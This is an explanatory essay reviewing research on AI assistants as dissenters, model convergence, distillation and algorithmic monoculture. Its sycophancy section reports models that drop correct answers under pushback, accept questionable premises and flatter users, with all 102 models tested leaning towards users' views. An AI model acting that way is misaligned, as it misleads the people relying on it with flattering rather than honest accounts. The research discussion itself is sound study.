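The experiment would have to be large. Doshi and Hauser needed 293 writers to detect the narrowing. If spreading people across several assistants removed a third of that narrowing, the effect would be a third as large, so detecting it equally reliably would take roughly nine times as many people, or about 2,600. Collecting several ideas from each person would reduce that number somewhat.

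## Can an AI assistant do what a human dissenter does?

The research on minority dissent supports consulting several assistants only if people react to an AI's disagreement roughly as they react to a person's. For example, Carla, who wants author talks at the library, would have to respond to an assistant that recommends lockers much as she would respond to Dev.

In the experiments on people, the dissenter seemed sincere, usually stuck to her position, risked being disliked for it, and belonged to a group with a shared task. An AI assistant differs on each point, though not always for the worse.

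### A view of its own

The effect of an assistant's disagreement depends on how people regard it, not on whether a language model can believe anything, which philosophers dispute. The authentic dissenter in Nemeth's first devil's advocate experiment was only a set of scripted messages, so text on a screen can stimulate thought if readers take it for somebody's real opinion.

If Carla tells an assistant to argue against author talks, or a company builds one that always objects, the assistant is clearly a devil's advocate, and Nemeth's results count against it.

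But Carla might instead ask two assistants an open question, and one might recommend talks and the other lockers. Nobody assigned the second assistant to disagree. Its preference may also be stable, like that of the model in Parikh's census that named gouda in all eight runs. This is closer to authentic dissent, although Carla may still think the answer is random, particularly if the same assistant recommended something else yesterday.

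*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence on how people see AI dissenters. In the study, 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed one question about values and one about facts in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, one agent disagreed with the participant throughout while the other two agreed. Some participants dismissed the agreeable agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. They shifted towards its view when they could check its reasoning. But when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original opinion.

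So people can treat an AI dissenter as an independent voice, but not reliably. An assistant told to object is less like a human dissenter because it has no sincere view. No published experiment seems to have compared assigned with unassigned AI dissent, so the comparison with human dissenters is untested for two assistants that simply answer differently.

### Giving way to the user

In Nemeth's recall experiments, a persistent dissenter helped more reliably than one who wavered. AI assistants have a reputation for wavering. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user or to give way when challenged.

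*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user pushes back. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, for example by offering emotional validation, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise. GPT-4o scores the models' open-ended responses, along with human responses as a baseline.

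Accepting the premise may be the most damaging of these habits for divergent thinking. Suppose Carla asks how to publicise her evening author talks. An assistant that accepts her premise might suggest posters and a newsletter, but it would be more useful to point out that many residents can't get to the library in the evening. Nemeth thought dissenters lead people to reconsider the problem, and an assistant could keep defending its advice about posters when Carla disagrees without ever having that effect.

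Sycophancy is widespread in current models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers people who had a decision to make and already leaned one way. It also tested a further 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the considerations for and against the person's leaning in each model's first response. All 102 models gave more considerations for the leaning than against it, and all tended to agree with people and flatter them. Sycophancy did not trend upwards over time.

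It isn't always a fault for an assistant to give mostly supporting reasons, since many people lean towards a sensible option. But it is a problem for someone who consults several assistants that they all lean towards the user. If Carla tells four assistants that she favours author talks, she will probably get four sets of reasons in favour and no dissent. She might be more likely to hear a different view if she asks before revealing her preference.

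Sycophancy makes an assistant a poor dissenter, but it could protect diversity among people who arrive with their own ideas. Suppose Amara brings an assistant her idea for a chess night and Dev brings his for lockers. If it encourages both of them, their ideas remain different, whereas an assistant that argued everyone towards author talks would narrow the pool. Dong and Yakura's results fit this possibility. When writers supplied their own metaphors and GPT-4o only explained them, the metaphors stayed about as diverse as without AI. Their experiment didn't measure sycophancy, though, and encouragement can't help people who arrive without an idea.

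These tests are also imperfect measures of persistence. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the early ones mainly record whether a model's final answer or opinion changes. They don't distinguish between acknowledging a user's concern and endorsing an unsupported claim, although a good dissenter can do the first without the second. The newer SycoBench-600 varies the kind of pressure the user applies, but most of its items have only one turn, so pressure can't build up. In Nemeth's second devil's advocate experiment, by contrast, the dissenter kept objecting for eight rounds.

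Developers can make models less agreeable. *FIGS* cites a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that a small amount of training on synthetic examples reduced sycophancy. It also cites work by Sharma and colleagues that linked sycophancy to human judgments that favor agreement, so a company that trains on those judgments has to counteract that bias. A simpler solution is to instruct the model to keep disagreeing, as Lee and Lee did with their dissenting agent. But the model is then playing an assigned role, and users who know this may discount its dissent as they would a devil's advocate's. Ordinary assistants are therefore weaker analogues of human dissenters because they are less persistent, and instructing them to persist adds another difference because their dissent is then assigned.

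### Dissent without a social cost

Nemeth suspects that authentic dissenters stimulate others' thinking partly because they show courage. An AI assistant has no job, friends or reputation in the group to lose, so its disagreement can't show courage in the same way. But the assistant also has no reason to keep quiet, and other people may find it easier to speak once it has objected.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior's pay supposedly depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group chose a new team leader and a contractor in separate text discussions. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

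Every group held two discussions, one of them without AI. In the other, half the groups had a GPT-4o agent that posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. The other half had the same agent, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors knew an AI was taking part but not that it might be relaying the junior's opinions.

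The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety here means feeling able to express disagreement in the group.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

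When the AI offered only counterarguments, juniors enjoyed the discussion more and felt less marginalised, but they felt no safer. One said that, with the AI also disagreeing, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". The AI seems to have made another person's disagreement less conspicuous, which is one of the things a human dissenter does.

When the AI relayed juniors' messages, the juniors wrote somewhat more but felt less safe and more marginalised than without AI. If the group ignored a relayed message, the junior knew it had ignored their own opinion, whereas they lost nothing when it ignored a counterargument the AI had written. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

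Some seniors also noticed that the agent's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible. It shifted because the software summarised what most of the group seemed to think and then argued against it. A separate check stopped the agent from repeating itself. Moscovici's consistent confederates, by contrast, held one position whatever the others thought.

These results are more about mood than decisions, and almost none of them are about ideas. About 80 per cent of the groups' final choices matched the seniors' preferences. Groups picked from three fixed options, so nobody could propose a fourth. The closest thing to a measure of ideas was a rating of how well the group considered diverse opinions. Juniors rated this about a point higher with counterarguments than without AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and only twelve juniors took part in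 each AI condition.

An earlier paper probably isn't an independent confirmation of the 2026 results. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 people in twelve groups, with and without AI counterarguments. Across all participants, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89, while psychological safety didn't change significantly. But the juniors' safety ratings with the AI have the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, so the later study seems to include the earlier one's groups.

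An AI faces no social penalty for dissenting, so it can object when a junior colleague wouldn't dare. This strengthens the analogy with a human dissenter whose role is to give others cover, but weakens it where people have to take the objection seriously. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which an AI often remained peripheral even when it nominally had an equal part in the decision.

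### One person and an opposing agent

Most people consult an assistant alone, so it has no majority to break up or vote to delay, and Carla can close the chat window. But privacy might make her less defensive than the people in Smith's discussion groups, because she can drop author talks without losing face. No experiment with AI dissent has compared private with public use, so the net effect is untested.

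Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, studied people working alone and counted their ideas. Forty-five design students redesigned a city website on which residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first round of ideas, a third of the students only reflected on their proposals. Another third read written guidance on conflicts among the people the website would affect. The rest faced a deliberately antagonistic agent based on GPT-4.1, which posted two sets of four objections on behalf of those people. Everyone then had 15 to 25 minutes to revise their work.

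| Between the two rounds | New ideas per student | Edited ideas per student | Deleted ideas per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone | 2.13 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Written guidance | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Opposing agent | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.27 |

Students who faced the agent edited more than three times as many ideas as those who only reflected. One student had proposed a chatbot to answer residents' questions. After the agent objected that older people might not use smartphones or computers, the student revised the idea so that the chatbot would record the problem and redirect the conversation to the city's call centre.

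Students who faced the agent added fewer new ideas than those who reflected alone and more than those who read the guidance, but neither difference was significant. Han and Martelaro conclude that the agent sharpened existing ideas more than it widened the range. Nemeth's theory would lead us to expect more new directions, so this result counts against the analogy, but only modestly, because each condition had just fifteen students and counting ideas doesn't measure how much they differ. An edited idea might be very different from the original.

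The students could also tell the agent to stop challenging an idea by placing it in a frame marked "Consensus", and eleven of the fifteen did so. Nobody at a library meeting can exempt an idea from Dev's objections this way. If people exempt the ideas they are most attached to, an opposing assistant may leave their main assumptions unchallenged.

The agent also tended to raise the same themes with different students, including accessibility, privacy, reluctance to rely on automation, and other ways to report problems. Some of its objections covered topics that neither of the other groups had thought of, so it may have broadened what individual students considered. But if every designer in a city used this agent, their proposals might all include the same telephone option and privacy notice. Han and Martelaro didn't measure how similar the students' proposals were, so we don't know whether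 a shared AI dissenter reduces the variety of proposals.

### When several assistants agree

Consulting several assistants doesn't guarantee disagreement. Parikh found that most models give the same answer to many simple questions. A user who gets the same recommendation from three assistants may feel she faces a majority, and Nemeth's research would then predict convergence on the shared answer.

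Before language models, evidence on whether people conform to machines was mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two robot versions of Asch's experiment, only one of which found significant conformity. More recent work with AI agents points towards conformity. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) randomly assigned people to discuss social issues with one, three or five agents. When the conversation's content was the same, several agents created more social pressure than one and shifted people's opinions more.

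*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) measured how much a single dissenting adviser matters. The 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. They could change their answer after seeing advice from AI advisers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each correct 70 per cent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

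The table covers participants with three advisers. The first two columns of figures show how often people who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer. The last two show how often people who were right kept their answer when the majority was wrong.

| Prediction | Switched, panel unanimous | Switched, panel split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept a correct answer, panel split 2–1 |
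|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People switched about half as often when one adviser dissented, and they were much better at keeping a correct answer. However, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign disagreement at random. It depended on the profile, and the profiles on which the advisers agreed may have been clearer, or harder to judge independently of the advice, so part of the effect could come from the profiles.

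Larger panels brought little benefit. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for those with one, and five advisers did no better than three. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Some participants found the disagreement confusing.

Participants with several advisers reported little pressure, with average ratings from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People seem to follow a majority of AI advisers more because they assume it is right than because they fear its disapproval, and that assumption can be enough by itself.

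Lee and Lee found a similar pattern when people discussed factual claims. Opinions changed fastest when all three agents opposed the participant, and people also became more confident. Opinions changed least when one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. Lee and Lee interpret the slower change as a sign of more deliberation, but these participants may simply have heard a weaker case for changing their minds. Differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, which are closer to most requests for ideas.

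Agreement among assistants can also look more informative than it is. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 2.7 per cent of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore correct about 93 per cent of the time (34.3 ÷ 37). If the three always give the same answer, a unanimous answer is correct only 70 per cent of the time. Assistants trained on much the same text fall somewhere between these two cases, and the user can't tell how reliable their agreement is.

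A request for library ideas has no single right answer, so if three assistants all recommend author talks, that mostly shows that author talks are a popular suggestion. A resident who takes the agreement as confirmation will settle on the same idea that other residents' assistants are recommending. The assistants then act as a majority rather than a dissenter, and consulting three of them could narrow the pool of ideas more than consulting one.

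### Several agents and one person's ideas

The experiments with agreeing and disagreeing advisers measured opinions and decisions. Few studies have given one person several AI agents and then looked at that person's ideas. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2025), 20 people brainstormed both with a single agent and with MultiColleagues, a system in which several GPT-4o personas with different professional backgrounds talk to one another and to the user. One participant and three of these personas explored ideas for karaoke in self-driving cars, then narrowed them down to a system that would respond to passengers' moods.

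Participants rated their results with MultiColleagues as more novel and of higher quality, and they elaborated more on their ideas. But they may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the process more, and the ratings don't measure how varied the ideas were. MultiColleagues also had a facilitator and separate modes for exploring and focusing, so the number of personas may not explain the difference. All the personas also ran on the same model.

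The essay experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes closer to the question, because some writers had models from two companies at once. But the two assistants weren't set up to disagree, so the result can't show what disagreement between models does to a person's ideas.

A better test would give everyone the same number of suggestions from two assistants. One group would get similar suggestions, a second would get differing ones, and a third would get differing ones along with each assistant's criticism of the other's suggestions. If people in the third group each produced a wider range of ideas than people in the second, the criticism would be having an effect like that of dissent.

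### Does the speaker matter if the ideas differ?

A defender of the analogy can argue that a dissenter's sincerity, persistence and courage don't matter, because she helps by bringing up something others had neglected, and an assistant can do that just as well. Nijstad and colleagues found that people who saw a wide range of ideas produced a wider range themselves, although nobody disagreed with them. In the hiring experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, disagreement improved decisions largely because groups said more about the best candidate, and a fact about a candidate is equally useful whoever mentions it.

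The design experiment supports this argument too. The students knew that an AI had generated the objections, but one said, "it's just so hard not to think about these points". Students who read the written guidance, which had no speaker, edited nearly as many ideas as those who faced the agent. Most of the effect on how students revised their proposals seems to have come from the content of the challenge.

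The main evidence against this view comes from Nemeth and colleagues, who found that the same arguments led to fewer and less creative solutions when they came from a devil's advocate, even one who believed her own case. But they compared a sincere speaker with one who had been assigned the role. They didn't test the same arguments without a speaker, or from a source that nobody expects to be sincere. People may discount a devil's advocate because she is visibly performing, and they might not react that way to a plain list of suggestions. The experiments therefore show that an argument can have less effect when its speaker was assigned to make it, but not that it needs a sincere speaker to have any effect. In the German studies, a devil's advocate helped, but less than real disagreement did, which also suggests that both content and source matter.

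How much the source matters may depend on what a person needs. Someone who has run out of ideas for the library can use a suggestion without caring who believes it. But if she has already committed to author talks, an objection will only change how she sees the problem if she takes it seriously, and she may find an AI easier to dismiss. Assistants look better suited to supplying ideas than to getting people to reconsider their views. For supplying ideas, the research on idea exposure is a better guide than the research on dissent.

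Researchers could test the disagreement directly by showing people the same objections under different labels. One group would be told that the objections came from a person who held the opposing view, a second that they came from an AI that had reached that view unprompted, and a third that they came from an AI that had been told to object. A fourth would see an unsigned list. Several participants in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment said they might have paid more attention to the AI's messages if a human had appeared to write them. That suggests the labels would affect how carefully people read, but it is still unknown whether they would also affect the range of ideas people then produce.

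## Would several assistants stay different over time?

Spreading people across several assistants helps only while those assistants give different answers. Developers replace their models every few months, so a difference between two assistants this year may disappear by next year. Since 2023, answers from different companies' models seem to have become more similar. Some training methods could continue this trend, though competition among users could counteract it.

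### Three years of releases

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that twelve developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models did the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and answered the 100 everyday requests that Jiang and colleagues had used.

To look for a trend, Patel and colleagues divided the models by release date into nine successive periods. Within each period, they paired models from different developers and measured the average distance between the two models' answers to the same request. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

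distance = starting level + slope × period number

A negative slope means more recent pairs give more similar answers. Some developers release far more models than others, so the researchers fitted the line 1,000 times, each time drawing one model at random from each developer in each period.

| Requests | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period | Slope per period |
|---|---|---|---|
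| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Everyday requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets of requests. From the first period to the ninth, they add up to a fall of about 0.11 on the Alternate Uses Task, which explicitly asks for unusual answers, and 0.013 on everyday requests. The fall on the Alternate Uses Task is more than a fifth of the starting distance, while the fall on everyday requests is only about 4 per cent. The smaller fall is more relevant to asking for library ideas, which is more like an everyday request than like listing uses for a shoe. But it is most visible among models released since 2025, so it could be the start of a faster change.

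The study used a single embedding model to turn each AI model's whole list of uses into one embedding. If newer models all format their lists in the same way, the lists could score as more similar even if the uses were no more alike. The few models from the earliest periods also had the most influence on the trend line. The 1,000 repetitions show that the trend doesn't depend on which model represents each developer, but they can't make up for the small number of early models.

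The study also shows only an association with release date, not its cause, because training data, post-training and other things changed over those years. For example, many newer assistants reason before they answer, and Parikh found that reasoning made most models' answers more conventional.

For people deciding whether to use several assistants, the biggest limitation is that each model answered each request only once. The possible gain from spread also depends on the distance within a model, and measuring that takes more than one answer per request. If the distance between models fell from 0.50 to 0.39 while the distance within a model stayed at 0.30, the possible gain would fall from 0.20 to 0.09. But if the distance within a model also fell by 0.11, the possible gain would stay at 0.20. Ideas from several assistants have probably become more alike, but that doesn't necessarily mean using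 several has become less worthwhile.

### Learning from one another's text

Overlapping training data and similar preference training help explain why models are alike now. Both could also make them more alike with each generation.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews what developers have disclosed about their training data. When developers update a model, they tend to reuse old data and add newer web text, which probably includes some of their rivals' output.

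Vu and colleagues tested the effect on three copies of a small language model, training one on science questions, one on school maths problems and one on school science questions. They then trained each copy for 15 generations on mixtures of its original data and text that all three had produced. When half of the data was this shared text, the three copies became about equally good at each task.

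Much of this convergence was an improvement, because copies caught up on each other's subjects. Like the library's residents, the models became more alike as each got better. But these questions had right answers, so the result doesn't show that the models' ideas would also converge. Vu and colleagues also assumed that models wrote all new text, but real web pages still include plenty of human writing.

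Preference training could have a similar effect. If every company trains its models towards what a typical rater likes, the models will become more alike as the companies get better at it. Raghavan suggests that the way people compare models may matter. On LMArena, a site that ranks models, users choose between two anonymous answers. If users instead chose among many answers at once, good but similar models might split the votes, and a distinctive model could rank highly even if it were somewhat worse.

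### Distillation

Companies also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) uses more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

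Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are in turn building products on Chinese open models. Two assistants with different names and owners could therefore run on closely related models, and a person who switched between them might gain little variety.

In the extreme case, distillation can make models almost identical. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained 20 "student" models on the same outputs from one "teacher". The students' answers closely matched the teacher's and hardly differed from each other. But the students also started as identical copies, whereas rival companies start from different pretrained models and use distillation for only part of their training. Learning from several teachers might not preserve much variety either,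 since Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers.

People in the field disagree about how much distillation matters. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argues that DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were too few to have much effect. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Even so, he doesn't consider distillation crucial to these companies' success.

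One of his reasons is that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. The model has to produce these attempts itself, so a rival's answers can't replace them. Lambert's later *How distillation is used today* concludes that distillation has less impact as this stage of training grows. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that distillation's effect "has been oversold", but accepts that a leading model's outputs make useful training data.

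Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that distillation is widely used in the post-training of this year's leading models. This is consistent with Lambert, because a widely used method can still make a modest contribution. Companies also often use their own large models to train smaller ones, which would make each company's models more like each other but not more like other companies' models.

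The dispute is mainly about how much distillation improves a model's abilities, not how similar its ideas become. The exchanges Anthropic described were mostly about coding, reasoning and using software tools. A model could learn from Claude how to fix programs and still suggest different ideas for a library.

But a model trained on a rival's answers could also pick up the rival's other habits. Lambert says that distillation matters most when a model learns from example answers, and that this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude. Parikh found that this stage of training produced the largest shift towards the answers assistants usually give. To test whether ideas also carry over, researchers could train an open model on a rival's coding answers and check whether its suggestions for a library move towards the rival's.

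### When people lose by being alike

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many people rely on the same or very similar models. Raghavan accepts that this makes people's work more alike, but argues that competition encourages variety. For example, a novelist gains little from an assistant that gives a hundred other novelists the same plot.

In Raghavan's mathematical model, each producer uses an assistant to make one item, such as a story or an advertisement. Each type of item has a value, which a producer receives in full if nobody else makes that type. If several producers make it, each receives less:

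producer's gain = value of the type ÷ (number of producers who made it)^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) sets the penalty for being alike. At 0 there is no penalty, at 1 the producers split the value equally, and above 1 each gets less than an equal share.

The model assumes that each assistant ranks possible answers from most to least likely. In the model, users can make the answers more or less evenly likely, but they can't change the order by rewording a request or raising the temperature. Real assistants keep to a fixed order only approximately. The model also assumes that all producers want the same thing and know what each type is worth.

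### A round of Scattergories

Raghavan illustrates the model with the word game Scattergories. Alice notices that Bob is secretly getting his answers from ChatGPT. She could use it too, but they might then give the same answers.

Suppose Alice and another player must each name a fish beginning with S. "Salmon" is worth 3 points, "swordfish" is worth 2, and players who give the same answer split its points. If both always say "salmon", each gets 1.5. Alice would do better to switch to "swordfish" and get 2.

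Now suppose that Bob says "salmon" with probability *p* and "swordfish" otherwise. Alice can expect these points:

- "Salmon": 3 × (1 − *p*) + 1.5 × *p* = 3 − 1.5*p*
- "Swordfish": 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.8. Alice should say "swordfish" if Bob says "salmon" more often than that, and "salmon" if he says it less often. If both players use the same strategy, they will therefore settle on saying "salmon" 80 per cent of the time.

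The players would earn more together if each said "salmon" 60 per cent of the time. Their combined score is the full value of every answer that at least one of them gives, which averages 3 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) + 2 × (1 − *p*²) and is highest when *p* is 0.6. But if Bob does this, Alice can expect 2.1 points for "salmon" and 1.6 for "swordfish", so she will always choose "salmon". Some of her extra points come from Bob's share, and she has no reason to care about his loss.

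| How the players answer | Chance that their answers differ | Average points for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Both always say "salmon" | 0% | 3.0 |
| Both say "salmon" 80% of the time, as competition leads them to | 32% | 3.6 |
| Both say "salmon" 60% of the time, the best shared strategy | 48% | 3.8 |
| One always says "salmon" and the other "swordfish" | 100% | 5.0 |

A second assistant could make the last row possible. If ChatGPT ranks "salmon" first, Alice can't get "swordfish" from it more than half the time, however she words her request. With an assistant that ranks "swordfish" first, she could get it every time. Neither player would then gain by changing their answer.

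The real game is harsher because matching answers score nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other player says "salmon", then "salmon" is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) points to Alice on average and "swordfish" is worth 2 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6. A severe enough penalty for matching can therefore lead competing players to the most useful level of variety.

Raghavan proves more general versions of these results for producers who share an assistant. Diversity increases when more producers compete or when the penalty for being alike grows. When producers all follow the same strategy, competition never leads to more diversity than is best for them as a group, and usually leads to less. But competing producers always achieve at least half of the greatest possible total value.

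### Tests with language models

Raghavan tested these predictions with the Scattergories problems and six small models from the comparison of rewording and switching. Raghavan sampled 2,000 answers from each model at each temperature, then calculated which temperature would earn a simulated player the most points against up to 14 others. Players who gave the same answer split the points.

As the theory predicts, players chose higher temperatures when they had more competitors, but not as high as was best for the group. The group lost only a little as a result. Players couldn't keep raising the temperature indefinitely, because the models eventually gave more wrong answers, such as "sandal" for a fish.

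Competition also changed which model was best. Llama 3.1 gave the most reliable single answer, but most of the variety it added at high temperatures came from wrong answers. Phi-3.5 made more mistakes but could give a wider range of correct answers. A simulated player choosing between the two would pick Llama when playing alone, but most players in a large group would pick Phi. In every pair of models, each model was chosen by some players once the group was large enough, even when one was clearly worse.

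A second test used four image generators to design app icons, and the producer whose image came closest to a target icon won. CogView4 came closest on average, but producers also chose the other three when there was enough competition. The images became more varied as the number of producers grew, though again less varied than would have been best. These tests support the theory's logic, but their results are calculations of what ideal players would do. Real people may not know how many others use the same model or which answers those people will get.

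Real people's AI-assisted writing also became more diverse when Jo and Raghavan rewarded originality in two experiments. In the story experiment, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50 per cent longer writing requests, without a matching gain in diversity. In both experiments, most of the extra variety seems to have come from people's own edits. This fits Raghavan's assumption that rewording a request doesn't change much. But participants had only one assistant, so the experiments can't show whether competition would lead people to switch to another.

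### When being different doesn't pay

Raghavan's argument applies only when people lose something by being alike. A teacher who uses an assistant to write homework problems usually loses nothing if a teacher elsewhere gets the same ones. But if the other teacher posts the solutions online, the first teacher's students can copy them.

Much everyday use of AI is like the first case. About 70 per cent of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, according to research that Patel and colleagues cite. Someone planning a child's birthday party has no reason to mind if a stranger is planning the same one. People can even gain from having similar ideas. If Carla and Dev both want the library to get a book van, two matching proposals might persuade the council more than one would.

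People also need to know that they are losing out when their ideas resemble everyone else's. A novelist may learn this from poor sales, but the residents in the library example see only that their own ideas have improved. If the council offered a prize for the most original proposal and published all the entries, residents would have a reason to differ and could tell whether they had.

Even when users want different assistants, developers have to supply them. Raghavan shows that, with enough competing producers, any assistant that ranks answers imperfectly leaves room for some rival, so developers could profit from serving a niche. But Raghavan takes the available assistants as given and doesn't show that a niche would be large enough to pay for training a model. AI companies competed hard during the years Patel and colleagues studied, and their models' answers still became more alike. This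 suggests that competition among AI companies isn't enough by itself to keep their models different, though it doesn't refute Raghavan's theory, which is about competition among users.

### Many models in a closed loop

A model that repeatedly trains on its own output can lose rare knowledge and get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether having several models would slow this decline.

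Researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own share and then wrote new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled all the new text, divided it equally among the copies and trained them on it. They repeated this for ten rounds, keeping the total amount of text the same for each group.

After each round, Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that wasn't in their training data. They used perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is about as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely words.

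The single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the original text, but it soon deteriorated. The 16 models started badly, since each was trained on only a small part of the text, and then improved. On average over the ten rounds, four models did best. This was true for both model types tested, OPT and GPT-2.

With a larger version of OPT, 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most and reduced the differences between groups. The best number of models still rose as the rounds went on.

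Hodel and West think a model learns little from text it could have written itself, while another model's text may contain something new. Dividing the text among more models also leaves each with less to train on, which limits the damage once the text has become poor. Their further tests suggest that training on less text can't fully explain the benefit.

This experiment is evidence that several models trained on different material can preserve knowledge that a single model would lose. It is much weaker evidence about human ideas, because it had no users and a model that predicts Wikipedia well might still recommend author talks to everyone who asks about a library.

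Hodel and West's study also doesn't show that the models stayed different. It measured diversity by the number of models, which would still be four even if all four had become identical. After the first round, every model trained on text from the same pool, so they may well have become more alike, as the models in Vu and colleagues' experiment did. The initial differences could have helped the group even as they disappeared.

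Hodel and West propose that governments monitor how similar models are and subsidise models trained on less common data. Patel and colleagues' method could help with the monitoring if it included several answers from each model, so that researchers could compare variety within models with variety between them. Subsidies might do more than monitoring to keep assistants different, provided developers didn't then train the subsidised models mainly on the same outputs as other models.
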